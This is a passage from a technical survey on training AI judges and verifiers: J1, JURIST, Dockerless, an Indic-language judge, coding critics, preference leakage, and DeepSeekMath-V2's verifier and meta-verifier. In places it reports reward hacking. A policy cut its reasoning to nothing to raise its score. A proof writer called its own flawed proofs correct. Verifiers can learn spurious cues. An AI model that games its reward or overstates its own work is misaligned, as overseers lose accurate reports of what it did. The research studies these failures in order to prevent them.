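A judge can learn the wrong cues even when its labels are accurate. Training reinforces any cue that separates winners from losers, and constructing the pairs can add cues that don't exist in ordinary work. For example, an answer to an altered instruction may mention details the user never asked about, and an inserted bug may differ in style from the code around it. A judge that learned only these cues would do very well on constructed pairs but badly on natural mistakes.

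Li, Shi and colleagues ran into a simpler version of the problem when they tested their grader. It rejected all the obvious mutations in an initial audit. They concluded that such cases can overstate a grader's reliability, so they made the mutations harder. A learned judge's score on obvious planted errors may likewise be a poor measure of how it handles subtle ones.

J1's results on other benchmarks count against the extreme form of the objection. The PPE Correctness pairs are ordinary responses from four models, and the JudgeBench pairs are responses from GPT-4o. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness and 11.4 on JudgeBench, so it must have learned more than the marks of altered instructions. But the losing MATH solutions in its training set contain natural errors, which could account for part of the gain. The largest improvement within PPE Correctness,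 from 73.1 to 86.0, was on MATH problems, and may reflect this.

Some of the gain may also come from general reasoning ability. A version of Llama 70B trained on 800,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, instead of on J1's pairs, scored 71.1 on PPE Correctness, only 1.8 points below J1. But it scored 54.6 on FollowBenchEval, compared with J1's 69.3. We would expect altered-instruction pairs to help most on this benchmark, because it tests whether an answer follows the instruction.

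The chat pairs may therefore have taught J1 to recognize more than a superficial cue but less than general quality. Good judgment includes noticing when an answer addresses a slightly different request. But two answers can both do what the user asked and still differ in clarity, depth or tone, and a pair built from an altered instruction provides little evidence about which of them is better.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

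Developers who use constructed labels mainly hope that judging is a general skill. If it is, they could train a judge on mathematics and code, where labels are cheap and accurate, and use it on essays or advice, where labels are not.

Even within code, a judge does not transfer perfectly from one set of problems to another. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to pick the better of two programs, using unit tests to label its choices. Most of its training problems were older and easier than those it would face in use, and weaker models had written the candidate programs. Training on a small set of examples closer to the intended use, either alone or added to the rest, gave no improvement.

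What helped was using the small set to decide how much each group of older problems should count. In the version trained with the same type of reinforcement learning as J1, the weight for an example changes roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times a$$

where *p* is the judge's chance of choosing a program that passes the tests, and *a* measures how far learning from this example also reduces the loss on the small set. At *p* = 0.5 the first factor is 0.5, at 0.99 it is about 0.1, and at 1 it is zero. Problems that the judge already gets right therefore have almost no influence. If *a* is negative, the weight falls.

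The weighting raised accuracy on hard problems from 69.0% to 71.6%, averaged over ten runs. A random choice would get 54.9% and a perfect judge 75.4%. Over all 131 test problems, the gain was 1.4 points, or fewer than two problems. The ten runs also repeated only the judge's sampling, not its training. Still, the failure of the simpler approaches suggests that a developer can't assume labels from easy problems will produce a good judge of hard ones.

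Qin and colleagues also tested judges trained for broader use. With programs from four models, choosing at random solved 53.0% of problems on average. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family reached 55.1%, and JURIST, which is about a fifth of the size, reached 58.0%. Transfer in the opposite direction, from general preferences to code, was therefore weak. If judging were a single skill, the larger general model should have done better.

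Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in mathematics. In *JudgeRLVR*, they trained a model to label solutions as correct or incorrect, using answer keys for 113,000 problems. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem so that the model could not do well by guessing from the problem's difficulty. They then trained the same model to solve problems and compared it with one trained only to solve them.

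The model that had first learned to judge averaged 79.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.1% for the other. On five benchmarks in other areas, including science, code and following instructions, it averaged 78.1% to the other's 73.7%. Most of the benefit outside mathematics seems to come from the judging stage, since a model trained only as a judge improved from 74.5% to 77.8% on those benchmarks.

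Practice at judging mathematics therefore helped the model in other subjects. However, Duo and colleagues measured how well it solved problems, not how well it judged solutions, and a program can check the answers in every benchmark. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model would be better at choosing between two pieces of advice.

Judges trained on a mixture of tasks provide more direct but less clean evidence. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on knowledge-question verdicts confirmed by an answer key, along with public preference data and chat pairs judged by a larger model. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 63.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 23.2 for a general Qwen model of the same size. On JudgerBenchV2, which uses real user queries and the majority verdict of three large models, the scores were 60.5 and 57.1. The two benchmarks calculate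 scores differently, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the improvement was much larger on JudgeBench, where answers could be checked.

The 70-billion-parameter J1 model shows a similar gap, gaining 7.2 points on checkable answers and 0.4 on human preferences. The human preference benchmark has 10,200 choices, so 0.4 points is only about 40 pairs. The smaller J1 model gained nearly as much on human preferences (3.9 points) as on checkable answers (4.5 points). It started at 56.4% on human preferences, not far above chance, so it may have had more to learn about comparing answers.

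A judge can learn about quality and still improve only slightly at matching human preferences. Chatbot Arena voters partly reward style, as the Skywork experiments found, and J1's 13.2-point gain on RM-Bench suggests that it became better at judging quality regardless of style. On RewardBench, the larger J1 model also improved by 12.7 points on hard chat prompts and 14.3 on safety, two categories without answer keys. These results offer the best support for the hope that a judge trained without human preference labels can handle open-ended work. They don't demonstrate transfer from checkable tasks, because more than three-quarters of J1's training pairs were chat pairs. Training on only its 5,000 mathematics pairs and testing on the same chat prompts would measure that transfer much more directly.

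## Verdicts and critiques from other models

Constructed pairs, test suites and answer keys work only for certain kinds of tasks. For other tasks, a developer can ask a stronger model to judge the work and train the verifier on its verdicts. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is an early example. A model compared pairs of answers against short written principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model. The broader practice of using a model's judgement as the reward became known as *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe its purpose as reducing the need for costly human preference data.

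A teacher model can supply its reasoning as well as its verdict. V and colleagues identify *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) as early work on training with *synthetic critiques*, or analyses written by a model. Human-written reasons, such as those EnGRICH uses, are much scarcer.

The most obvious advantage of teacher labels is their lower cost. Skywork's annotators took about nine months to produce roughly 100,000 labels, while a model can label that many pairs at a speed limited only by how much computation the developer can pay for. A teacher also applies the same instructions to every item, although this makes its mistakes consistent too.

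Coverage may matter even more. Aggarwal and colleagues built a set of 248,000 problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and piecewise functions, which a program often fails to match correctly. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based matcher disagreed with OpenAI's o3, and o3 was right in 94% of them, according to human labels. A small policy trained with the rule-based matcher improved from 13.3 to 16.3 on a set of benchmarks. It reached 31.8 when GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared the answers instead. With a weaker model, the score fell to 9.5, even though that model agreed with the human labels on 83% of the 168 disputed cases.

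Model verdicts can therefore be much better than rules or bad enough to ruin training. Some developers keep a teacher's judgement only when an independent fact confirms it. Others accept it without confirmation, usually because they have nothing to check it against.

### Dockerless: analyses that match the tests

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted a verifier for coding agents that did not need to run tests. Testing usually requires a separate environment for each project, packaged with a tool called Docker, and many private or old projects have no working environment.

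Their verifier reads the issue, the agent's patch and a reference patch known to be correct. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else might break. For each question, a copy of the model searches the project with read-only commands and reports the evidence it finds. The verifier then answers 1 for a correct patch or 0 for an incorrect one, and the probabilities of the two answers give a score, as in SWE-RM.

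Zeng and colleagues made the training data by having a much larger model, GLM-5, work through the same procedure on patches that already had test results. They kept a record of its work only when its verdict matched those results. They also removed malformed records and very short or very long searches, and allowed at most four failed patches for every successful one. The remaining records covered 3,700 issues. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce these records in full, including the questions and searches.

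They tested the verifier on 776 patches, half of which had passed their tests.

| Verifier | AUC, SWE-bench Verified | AUC, Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| GLM-5, the teacher | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |

Dockerless, the student, beat its teacher, GLM-5, but the comparison favours Dockerless. GLM-5 had the reference patch but did not search the project. It also gave only a yes or no, so two patches with the same verdict tie, while Dockerless's finer scores can still rank them. Searching cannot explain the whole gain, because Dockerless scored 0.783 on SWE-bench Verified without asking any questions. Some of the remaining gain probably comes from the filter, which gave Dockerless information about the test results that GLM-5 did not have.

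Zeng and colleagues then used Dockerless to train a coding agent, also based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They collected 16,000 trajectories without project environments, fine-tuned the agent on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest, and then trained it with 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
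| Fine-tuned on Dockerless's selection | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning with Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Reinforcement learning with Dockerless produced most of the improvement that real tests did on the first two benchmarks. It produced none on Pro, where real tests added only 0.4 points. On Multilingual and Pro, selecting trajectories for fine-tuning helped more than the reinforcement learning that followed. The reinforcement learning ran for only fifty steps, so the policy had little time to find patches that fool the verifier.

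Dockerless mainly saves the work of setting up environments. Scoring a patch takes longer than with the DeepSWE verifier, but it accounts for only about 7% of the total time per attempt because the agent's own work takes much longer. Dockerless still needs a correct reference patch for every task, including the tasks it scores during training, so it cannot provide a reward for an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

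### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A teacher's verdict can match the tests even when its analysis is wrong. Suppose a patch fails because it crashes on an empty list. The teacher misses this, wrongly claims that the patch calls a function that doesn't exist, and answers 0. The verdict matches the tests, so the false claim becomes training data.

This can happen often because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a teacher analyses 60 of 100 patches soundly and gets all 60 verdicts right. On the other 40 its analysis is wrong, but half of its verdicts still match. The filter keeps 80 analyses, of which 20, or 25%, are unsound, down from 40% before filtering. But if the teacher can try each patch up to four times, and each unsound analysis has an independent 50% chance of a matching verdict, about 37 or 38 of the 40 badly analysed patches will pass, and the unsound share rises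 to about 38%.

Zeng and colleagues write that their filter teaches the verifier to reason its way to a verdict instead of relying on lucky matches, but a filter that checks only the verdict cannot guarantee this. Their benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because it measures only scores. V and colleagues describe SyncPL, which also filters critiques by criteria such as logical consistency. Another option is to train a second verifier to check the critiques.

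The filter also makes mistakes when the tests are faulty. If GLM-5 finds a real bug that the tests miss, its verdict doesn't match the label, so the filter discards the correct critique and keeps only analyses of that patch that overlooked the bug.

The harm a false critique does depends on how it is used. In Dockerless, only the final score reaches the policy. But a coding agent that acts on a false critique could waste many steps looking for a function that doesn't exist.

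### A judge for Indian languages

Independent facts are hard to find for open-ended requests, particularly in languages with little preference data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that the company Gnani.AI built as a research experiment alongside a model for English and eight Indian languages. The company did not include the judge or the policy trained on it in its release.

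Some of the prompts were written in Indian languages, and others were translated from English. Two models answered each prompt, and a third, Google's Gemini Flash, compared the two answers on a seven-point scale. It labelled 98,327 of 98,744 pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Nobody checked the resulting judge's verdicts against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

The judge started from Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. It reads two responses and writes its reasoning, a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking. In training it received 4 points for a correct ranking and lost points for scores that were far from the label or inconsistent with its own ranking. It lost 8 points for a verdict that the program couldn't read, so every readable verdict scored higher than an unreadable one. The Indian-language set supplied 72.4% of the training examples.

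The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter judge from NVIDIA. On the hard part of the benchmark, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 86.4 and the NVIDIA judge scored 77.4. This is good evidence that it can separate substance from style, but it does not show how well it judges answers in Telugu.

For reinforcement learning, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compared each response with its two neighbours in a ring. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 for every possible pair, and each response appears once first and once second.

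Training against the judge raised scores by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark. Scores also rose by 6.3 points on an Indian-language version of MMLU-Pro and by 4.4 on a test of following instructions in Indian languages. The labels, together with the rest of the training, therefore improved scores on tests that do not depend on Gemini Flash's verdicts.

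Scores for extracting an answer from a passage fell by 24 to 38 points. The model usually still gave the correct answer, but it had started putting it in a sentence. These benchmarks use a version of F1 based on overlapping words. Suppose the expected answer is "Chennai" and the model writes a ten-word sentence containing it. The sentence includes every expected word, but only a tenth of its words are correct, so its F1 is 18, compared with 100 for "Chennai" alone.

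Translation suffered more. When a task called for English, the model wrote in the right script 98.6% of the time before training against the judge, but only 24.5% of the time afterwards. After training, it often copied the original Indian-language text instead of translating it.

### Bad labels or a bad set-up?

The longer answers probably come from the labels. Raj and colleagues describe the long answers as a conversational habit that carried over to tasks that need short ones. Gemini Flash compared chat responses, for which a full sentence often seems more helpful than a single name. Even if every label was right for its prompt, the judge could have learned nothing about when a bare name is better if the set lacked such cases.

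The loss of English is harder to explain. The judge may have seen few cases in which an Indian-language text required an English answer. The policy's reward also included a separate term for script consistency, which could have encouraged copying if it favoured the prompt's script. The company had seen a similar failure before, when a language reward that applied only to Indian languages led a model to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. Repeating the training without the script term would help distinguish the two explanations.

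A small human check of the labels would also help. Speakers of the four languages could review 400 randomly chosen pairs to estimate the overall agreement rate to within about five percentage points. At the pace of Skywork's team, this would take about a day. It would not find every pattern of error, but it would give a first estimate of accuracy.

Other failures would have happened even with perfect labels. The judge could not see the policy's hidden reasoning, so the team added a reward for keeping it short. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A target that penalised both long and short reasoning still cut the length by 60% and lowered the score on a mathematics competition benchmark by more than 25 points. The team eventually penalised only reasoning longer than a generous limit.

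Limiting the judge's output to 4,096 tokens lowered its JudgeBench score from 88.3 to 83.7 because some of its analyses ended before the verdict.

The team also tried mixing in mathematics and multiple-choice problems that a program could grade, at 30% of the prompts. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that all 16 attempts get the same grade is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

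If the policy answers a problem correctly with probability *p* = 0.5, the answers in a group almost never all get the same grade, but at *p* = 0.95 they do 44% of the time. Such groups provide no training signal, so the system discarded them. This removed 35–49% of the groups graded by a program and none of those ranked by the judge, which changed the ratio of judge-ranked to program-graded groups from the intended 70:30 to about 80:20. Raj and colleagues stopped the run after 30 steps and blamed a pool with too many problems that were very easy or very hard for the policy.

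Distillation worked better. The model from before training against the judge served as a teacher, supplying its next-token probabilities at every position of the new model's responses. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks, although the prompts included no translation or answer-extraction tasks. The new model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but some other scores fell, including Indian-language grade-school mathematics, which lost 4.8 points. The repair also required an earlier model that still did these tasks well, and it did not correct the judge.

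### Matching a teacher's scores

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge for mathematics on verdicts from a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, the small policy they planned to improve, and the teacher labelled each solution as correct or incorrect. They selected a balanced set of 18,774 labelled examples and used it to train the judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, by the J1 method.

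The labels were easy to obtain, and because the solutions came from the policy itself, the judge learned from the kinds of mistakes it would have to detect. Aggarwal and colleagues report that judges trained on other models' solutions gave less accurate rewards.

They used several judges to train the same policy on 3,000 problems, without showing any of them the correct answers.

| Judge providing the reward | Mathematics, average of five competitions | Physics |
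|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.20 | 15.57 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 35.96 | 16.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's own starting model | 38.84 | 17.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher | 41.29 | 16.36 |
| Qwen3-32B, before judge training | 41.88 | 16.48 |
| Qwen3-32B, after judge training | 43.41 | 18.75 |

The trained judge was a better source of rewards than its teacher, but in mathematics it was already slightly better before training on the teacher's labels. Judge training accounted for 1.5 of the 8.2 points gained in the mathematics average, and most of the gain came from using a capable reasoning model as the judge. In physics, judge training accounted for 2.3 of the 3.2 points gained.

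The teacher may also have had reference answers when it labeled solutions. The problems came from datasets that include them, and the method allows the teacher to use them. If it did, the labels would be better than the verdicts the same model gave during policy training, when it had no reference answers.

A student can also outperform its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random, because they can average out over many labels, as they can with unreliable tests. The student will still learn any mistake the teacher makes consistently.

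A verifier trained on another model's labels often performs worse than that model, as the Qwen team's step verifier did on ProcessBench. Even if the labels are good, a small verifier may be unable to reproduce the larger model's judgement.

### Small critics for coding agents

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to comment on a coding agent's work every five or ten steps. The models learned to imitate critiques written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For each critique, Claude read the trajectory so far, checked for 12 types of error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggested a general direction without writing any code.

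They removed malformed critiques but deliberately did not filter the rest by whether the agent completed the task. Success depends more on the agent than on the critic, so that filter would have discarded good advice given to weak agents. Running the agent many times from the same point, with and without the advice, would be a more direct check, but it would take a lot of compute.

After this first stage, a separate model assessed 132 critiques and judged 67% of the teacher's both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. More than half of the student's critiques were roughly right but too vague. The team therefore had the 4-billion-parameter student write ten critiques at each point, asked Opus to choose the best and worst, and trained the student to prefer the best over the worst.

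The critics were then tested with six agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Opus 4.6 as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | not tested |
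| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | not tested |

With the better of the two trained critic sizes, scores rose by 5.6 to 16.0 points. These scores are slightly inflated because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two intervals for each configuration. For GLM-4.7-Flash, an untrained critic provided more than half of the gain, so some agents apparently benefit just from having another model interrupt them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic lowered scores, while the trained one raised them a great deal.

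The teacher, Opus, was far better than the trained 8-billion-parameter critic in both cases where the team tested it, but it was more expensive. With the two Qwen agents, the whole system cost $0.17 to $0.27 per task with Opus and $0.03 to $0.04 with the trained critic.

Critiques that suggested specific code helped the agent most but were slightly worse for training a smaller critic. When Opus could make such suggestions, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%, partly because the agent copied them. In 23 of 50 tasks examined, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from the critic. Students trained on these critiques scored 1.2 points lower with one agent and 0.6 lower with the other than students trained on general advice. These are differences of only six and three tasks, but they fit the team's explanation that a small critic cannot reliably write the code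 itself.

Opus both wrote the examples and chose the preferred critiques, so the student could have learned Opus's preferences as well as its skill. This can't inflate the test results, because hidden tests determine whether a patch works. It could inflate results when the final evaluation also depends on a model's judgment.

### Favouring related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what can happen in that case. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three original models also judged the students against one another. A judge that prefers its own student's style will give that student a higher win rate than another judge would.

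For two models *i* and *j*, let $W_{ii}$ be the win rate that judge *i* gives its own student, and $W_{ij}$ the win rate that judge *j* gives the same student. The team's measure for that student simplifies to

$$\frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}$$

The score is the average of this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, the score is 20%. With students based on Qwen2.5-14B, the score was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. The results with a Mistral student followed the same pattern.

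The measure detects a bias only when two judges disagree, so judges that share a bias can still score near zero. These experiments also used models from 2024 and studied evaluation, not the training of verifiers. But a verifier trained on a judge's biased verdicts would probably learn the bias, and could then reward a policy for writing like models related to the judge.

A judge can also be linked to a model less directly than a teacher is to its student. Li and colleagues include models from the same family, and models built from another model or its outputs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a 2026 study of judges for tasks with text and images, nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models suggested a preference within the family. The paper also found that every judge it tested had some preference for its own outputs, though GPT-4o's was fairly small.

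Measurements of self-preference of the kind that *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports can greatly exaggerate the bias if they are uncorrected, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not know that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using other models of similar ability for comparison. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, seven of 11 models still clearly preferred their own answers after the correction.

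A developer could check a model for bias toward its own answers before choosing it as a teacher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies answers to medical questions, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer. If the model ranks its answer first and the outside judges rank it third on average, the difference is two places. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model does not appear biased merely because it writes good answers.

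Another defence limits what the verifier can learn from the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a rubric of named behaviours and uses preference labels to weight each one. It can also fix the direction of each behaviour's effect, so that a desirable behaviour never lowers the reward and an undesirable one never raises it. For example, if a teacher tends to favour flattery but the rubric lists it as undesirable, the labels can reduce the penalty for flattery to zero but cannot turn it into a bonus. Someone still has to write the rubric and decide which behaviours are desirable.

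## Expert marks that seed automatic labels: DeepSeekMath-V2

Teacher models have long been poor judges of mathematical proofs, so their labels for proofs are unreliable. Answer keys don't help with a problem such as "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", which has no final answer for a program to match. Even when a problem has a final answer, ProcessBench showed that getting it right doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only if it's written in a formal language.

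Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. They therefore began with marks from mathematical experts, then gradually handed the labelling over to models.

### Marks for proofs

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds.

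Experts then marked a random sample of the proofs against a written rubric. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result to get full marks.

The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the rubric, writes an analysis of any flaws, and gives its own score. If the expert's mark is $s$ and the verifier's score is $s'$, the reward is

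$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as the output follows the required format. If the expert gave 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

This formula encourages hedging. Suppose a verifier estimates a 40% chance that the expert mark is 0, a 20% chance that it is 0.5, and a 40% chance that it is 1. Answering 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5. A middle score can therefore indicate either uncertainty or a minor flaw.

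A more serious weakness is that the reward doesn't depend on whether the verifier's analysis is correct. The filter in Dockerless has the same weakness. Suppose an expert gives 0 to an induction proof because it lacks a base case. A verifier that also gives 0, but only because it wrongly reports a division by zero, earns the full reward. False complaints do more harm here than in Dockerless, because DeepSeek's system revises proofs in response to them.

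Even strong models often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' annotations.

### Marks for the analyses

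DeepSeek's remedy was to have experts mark the verifier's analyses too. An analysis gets 0 if every flaw it reports is wrong and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the reported flaws are real but its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't follow from them. Otherwise it gets 1. The team trained another model, the *meta-verifier*, to reproduce these marks, and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

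$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The invented division by zero now earns nothing, because $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.

The rubric for analyses penalises invented flaws but not missed ones. The meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept an error analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Missed flaws lower the reward only by making the verifier's score less accurate. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it omits a detail. A verifier that overlooks the omission and gives the proof 1 receives a reward of 0.5 (0.5 for the score × 1 for the analysis). A verifier that gives the correct 0.5 because of an invented flaw receives 0 (1 for the score × 0 for the analysis).

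With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain could come from analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being more truthful. Expert marks on a fresh sample of analyses from before and after the change would show whether this happened.

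### A proof writer that marks itself

DeepSeek then used the verifier's score as the reward for training a model to write proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, this model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so DeepSeek also rewarded honest self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward. The other 24% comes from the agreement between the model's score for its own proof and the verifier's score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the self-analysis.

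The rewards below assume that the meta-verifier gives the self-analysis full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always pays more than hiding it, but fixing the flaw pays the most.

### Labelling without experts

As the proof writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs labels for the new proofs. Experts take longer to mark these, so DeepSeek first gave them several of the verifier's analyses as a guide to possible flaws. Reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and it is also the meta-verifier's job. This suggested a way to label proofs automatically:

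1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes *m* checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

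Suppose *n* is 16 and *k* is 2. Eleven analyses find nothing wrong, three give the proof 0.5, and two give it 0. If the checks confirm both zeros, the label is 0. If they confirm only one of the zeros, the proof gets no automatic label. If they reject all five low scores, the label is 1.

The checks matter because running many analyses also produces many false alarms. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, sixteen analyses will produce at least one false alarm for 81% of sound proofs.

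This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training iterations. Experts still influenced the labels, but only through models trained on their earlier marks.

### Independent checks and shared blind spots

Repeated analysis can turn an unreliable verifier into a thorough one, provided that its failures are independent. Suppose one analysis has a 0.2 chance of finding the flaw in a proof. The chance that at least one of sixteen finds it is

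$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{16} = 0.97$$

With *k* = 2, at least two analyses must find the flaw, which happens 86% of the time. Exactly one finds it another 11% of the time. If the checks confirm that analysis, the proof is discarded or sent to an expert, so it still isn't falsely labeled 1.

But a detection rate of 0.2 may be an average over very different proofs. Suppose the verifier has a 0.8 chance of spotting the flaw in 25 out of 100 flawed proofs and no chance with the other 75. The average is still 0.2, but sixteen analyses will catch only 25 flawed proofs, instead of the 97 expected if every proof had a 0.2 chance. The other 75 get a label of 1, and running more analyses won't change that. The meta-verifier can't catch these flaws either, because it only checks flaws that an analysis has reported.

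Training on these false labels could make the blind spot worse, because the verifier learns to accept the flaw and then rewards the proof writer for repeating it.

ScalePRM's votes on solution steps were also less accurate than they would have been if independent, and the gap is much larger in Kong and colleagues' results. Their trained verifier rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs in one pass, and 85.0% when an objection from any of eight passes was enough to reject a proof. If each pass had an independent 23% chance of missing each flaw, eight passes would miss only about one flawed proof in 128,000. The eight-pass rule lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas independent passes would have lowered it to about 19%. The passes mostly repeated one another's verdicts, both right and wrong.

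Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested larger numbers of votes with GPT-OSS-120B. They set the rejection threshold so that the model wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. On research-level problems, it caught 35.6% of the invalid solutions with either 16 or 64 votes. On problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, the rate fell from 41.4% with 16 votes to 39.7% with 64.

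Nie and colleagues had the same model divide each solution into parts, search every part for errors, and then check each proposed error separately. This worked better than asking the model the same question again, catching 58.0% of the invalid research-level solutions under the same 5% limit.

They also found support for DeepSeek's assumption that a reported flaw is easier to check than a whole proof. GPT-OSS-120B's AUC was 0.90 when it judged whether a proposed error was real and serious, and 0.68 when it judged complete solutions. However, GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference verdicts on the proposed errors, so the higher figure partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models.

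### Competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's final model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It selected the best proofs, revised them using the analyses, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a maximum of 16 times.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
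| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beats the best human score of 90. Shao and colleagues say that "mathematical experts" graded the proofs, but do not describe these experts as official contest graders. The system that Google DeepMind (2025) entered in the same olympiad also solved five of the six problems, but IMO coordinators officially graded its solutions, using the criteria they applied to students.

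The contests provide some evidence about the verifier's accuracy. Every problem that the experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. But this evidence covers only 24 problems, and all the proofs came from a system that had searched extensively for proofs the verifier would accept.

Other results in the paper provide weaker evidence. DeepSeek reports that its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but DeepSeek used its own verifier to mark the answers. It had trained its model to score well on that verifier, an advantage the other two models lacked.

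### Figures DeepSeek did not publish

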